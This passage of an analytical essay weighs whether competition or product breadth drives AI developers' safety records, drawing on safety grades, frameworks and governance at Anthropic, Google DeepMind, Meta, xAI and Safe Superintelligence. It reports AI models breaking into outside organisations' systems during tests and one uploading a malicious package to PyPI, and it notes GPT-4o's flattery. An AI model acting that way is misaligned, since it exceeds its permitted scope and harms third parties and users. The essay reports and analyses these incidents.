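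The argument has some force, because a pause by one developer does little good if another trains an equally dangerous model a month later. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made its pledge, and the pledge mattered most when keeping it would be expensive. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B−, partly for its detailed definitions and plans for outside review.

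A weaker promise also doesn't prove that a company will be less cautious. Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, nine months after it stopped promising such pauses. The weaker promise mainly means that outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a pause it decides against.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package, which ran on 15 systems, to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

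Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show whether the test was misconfigured because of haste, too few staff or an ordinary mistake, but the company's narrow range of products did not prevent the failure. In response, Anthropic said in August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The number of incidents is a poor basis for ranking developers because it depends on how closely each company looks for them. Three break-ins at one company may also do less harm than one large attack at another.

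### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic designed its November 2026 share sale to keep control with its founders. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Investors who buy ordinary shares can't outvote them until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts with no financial interest in the company. The trust could in theory replace directors who let commercial aims override safety. However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to be better at ordinary corporate governance than at judging AI safety.

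Founder control matters most for precautions that investors dislike. The prospectus doesn't show what Anthropic spends on safety, and shareholders who think it spends too much or too little can't vote the founders out. The Los Angeles Times also raises the question of what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders had stopped caring about safety. The founders already controlled Anthropic's direction when it dropped the pledge to pause, so protection from shareholders doesn't guarantee that the company won't give in to competitive pressure.

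### Google and the turn towards Gemini

Google's funding of DeepMind shows that a broad company can support long-term research. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and covered its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. With that support, DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two DeepMind researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A start-up that depended on its own sales could hardly have funded the work for that long.

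Increased competition changed the conditions for this research. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, put much of its effort into Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot.

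In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was also holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers found it harder to get approval to publish. Competition from OpenAI explains the timing of these changes much better than Google's breadth does, because Google had sold advertising, phones and video services long before them.

Safety research at Google DeepMind appears to have grown during the same period. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling in size. They did not say what share of all staff the team made up, and that share may have fallen. Still, a very broad company was adding alignment researchers while it shifted its focus towards its main product.

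Some of Google's safety work exists because of its breadth. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-made content so that software can recognise it. A company that generates video needs this much more than one that sells coding tools. But watermarking does nothing to solve alignment, so a developer could do very well on one and badly on the other.

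Google's size may also make responsibility harder to trace. The institute's reviewers couldn't identify any body inside Google DeepMind that could stop a release without executives' approval. Google DeepMind told the institute it had fully implemented its safety framework, while Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said it was still working on its framework. These are self-reports, and a vague framework is easier to implement fully than a demanding one.

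Google DeepMind also told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and had not mentioned them in the model card. Small changes may be harmless, but GPT-4o's excessive flattery came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

Google and Meta also disclosed incidents in 2026 that resembled those at OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Straits Times noted. All four companies give increasingly capable agents tools and tasks in test environments, and this is more likely to have caused the incidents than their product ranges.

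### Meta and xAI

Meta's record on long-term research has worsened while its safety grade has improved. Yann LeCun founded its research group FAIR in 2013, and for about a decade the group published widely on problems with no immediate use in Meta's products. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers, and the company responded by hiring Alexandr Wang to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. That October it cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, and LeCun left soon after to start his own company.

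Meta already ran several social networks during FAIR's best years, and advertising on them paid for the lab's research. FAIR declined after Meta suffered a setback in the race for better models. A broad company can therefore support research for a long time and still withdraw that support when a competitor gets ahead.

The Future of Life Institute raised Meta from sixth place to fourth in the same half-year that FAIR's influence was shrinking. Reviewers noted that Meta had done more safety tests and described its risks in more detail, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Testing and long-term research can evidently move in opposite directions at one company, so a good grade for testing is little evidence of how the research is faring.

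xAI has had little safety work to lose. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking the results of xAI's tests to its decisions about releases. xAI had already released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, seven months before it joined SpaceX, so the rocket business can't have caused its poor record. Joining SpaceX could still affect what happens next. SpaceX can give xAI money for safety staff, but it also sells large amounts of computing power to Anthropic, and its managers have to decide whether processors earn more from a customer or from Grok.

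### What Safe Superintelligence can teach

Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a pure test of the claim. When Sutskever and his partners founded it in June 2024, they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They argued a company with one goal and nothing to sell could protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

In its first year, Safe Superintelligence showed that investors would fund a narrow developer without any product. It raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025. Few founders could do the same, because investors were betting largely on Ilya Sutskever's reputation. The company also has to make the money last, since it has no sales to replace what it spends.

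Safe Superintelligence faced competition even though it had no products. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company and then hired Daniel Gross, its chief executive and one of its three founders. Later that year Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to release nothing before superintelligence might change, partly because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use.

None of this shows how much safety work Safe Superintelligence does or how good that work is. The Future of Life Institute selects companies mainly by the capabilities of the models they have released, and SaferAI grades published frameworks, so neither can assess a company that has released no models and published no framework. The company's silence protects its ideas from competitors, but it also prevents other developers from using any safety methods it discovers.

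### How rivals can relax a safety framework

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks contain some of the clearest evidence about competition, because each has a clause on what the company may do if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's earlier policy already had one in October 2024, sixteen months before the company dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI added one in April 2025.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 |
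|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic has no significant lead |
| What may change | The safeguards OpenAI requires | The safeguards Anthropic requires | Whether Anthropic considers a pause |
| Main conditions | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival | Admit the overall risk and press the US government for regulation | Publish reports on risks |

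OpenAI's clause depends on something a rival has done, which outsiders can often check. Anthropic's newer condition can apply even when every rival is behaving carefully, because it depends on who is ahead. Amodei says the leading companies are close together, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met. It is hard to say which is weaker overall, because OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards and Anthropic's concerns pausing.

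The clauses can lower standards even if everyone keeps their promises. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, and two rivals all promise eight weeks of tests, and each reserves the right to do less if another company does. If a fourth company releases a similar model after two weeks of tests, all three are then allowed to shorten theirs. Armstrong and colleagues' race model has the same structure.

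Neither clause mentions a company's product range. If Larch closed its video app, its rivals' tests would be as short as before and it could still use the clause. OpenAI's decision to close the Sora app likewise did not change the condition under which it may lower its safeguards. The clauses are the clearest way to separate competition from breadth, because in them the companies wrote that competition would make them change course.

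The record so far does not suggest that developers with other income are less willing to use such a clause, even though they could better withstand falling behind for a while. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has effectively abandoned the commitments to pause in its earlier frameworks and that Meta has also weakened its own. Google and Meta both make enormous profits from advertising. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

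The clauses show only what companies have reserved the right to do. OpenAI may never use its clause, and managers could relax precautions for other reasons without invoking it. A shortage of testers caused by a new product would not appear in a safety framework.

### Purpose, leadership and ownership

A company's founding purpose explains its grade at least as well as its breadth does. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and then chose a fairly narrow business. Mistral's business is also narrow, but the institute's reviewers found that its leaders play down the most serious risks. The two companies' ratings are far apart, which suggests that caring about safety matters more than having few products.

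But a founding purpose can fade or mean different things to different people. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose stated aim was to benefit humanity, and DeepMind's founders talked about the dangers of advanced AI before Google bought the company. Both received lower grades than Anthropic. They are also older and have faced commercial pressure for longer, so it would be fairer to compare their 2026 grades with Anthropic's in 2031.

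Leaders' statements about danger are a weaker guide. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed a call for a six-month pause in 2023, yet xAI has the lowest grade of the American developers. The institute found that reassuring public statements by executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI often differed from how their companies behaved. Leaders' decisions are more informative. Anthropic's founders accepted a six-week delay in training, and OpenAI's executives refused to delay tests for better monitoring, although each company has also made decisions that suggest the opposite.

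Founder control doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones either. Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of its votes on most matters, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold one at Google's parent company, and Musk controls SpaceX. Their AI developers received grades ranging from C+ to F. By contrast, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, but OpenAI scored close to Google DeepMind. Control lets founders protect safety work from impatient investors if they want to, and the members of Anthropic's trust could object if its founders didn't. Founder control protects safety work much less when the founders themselves believe that falling behind a rival would be the greater danger.
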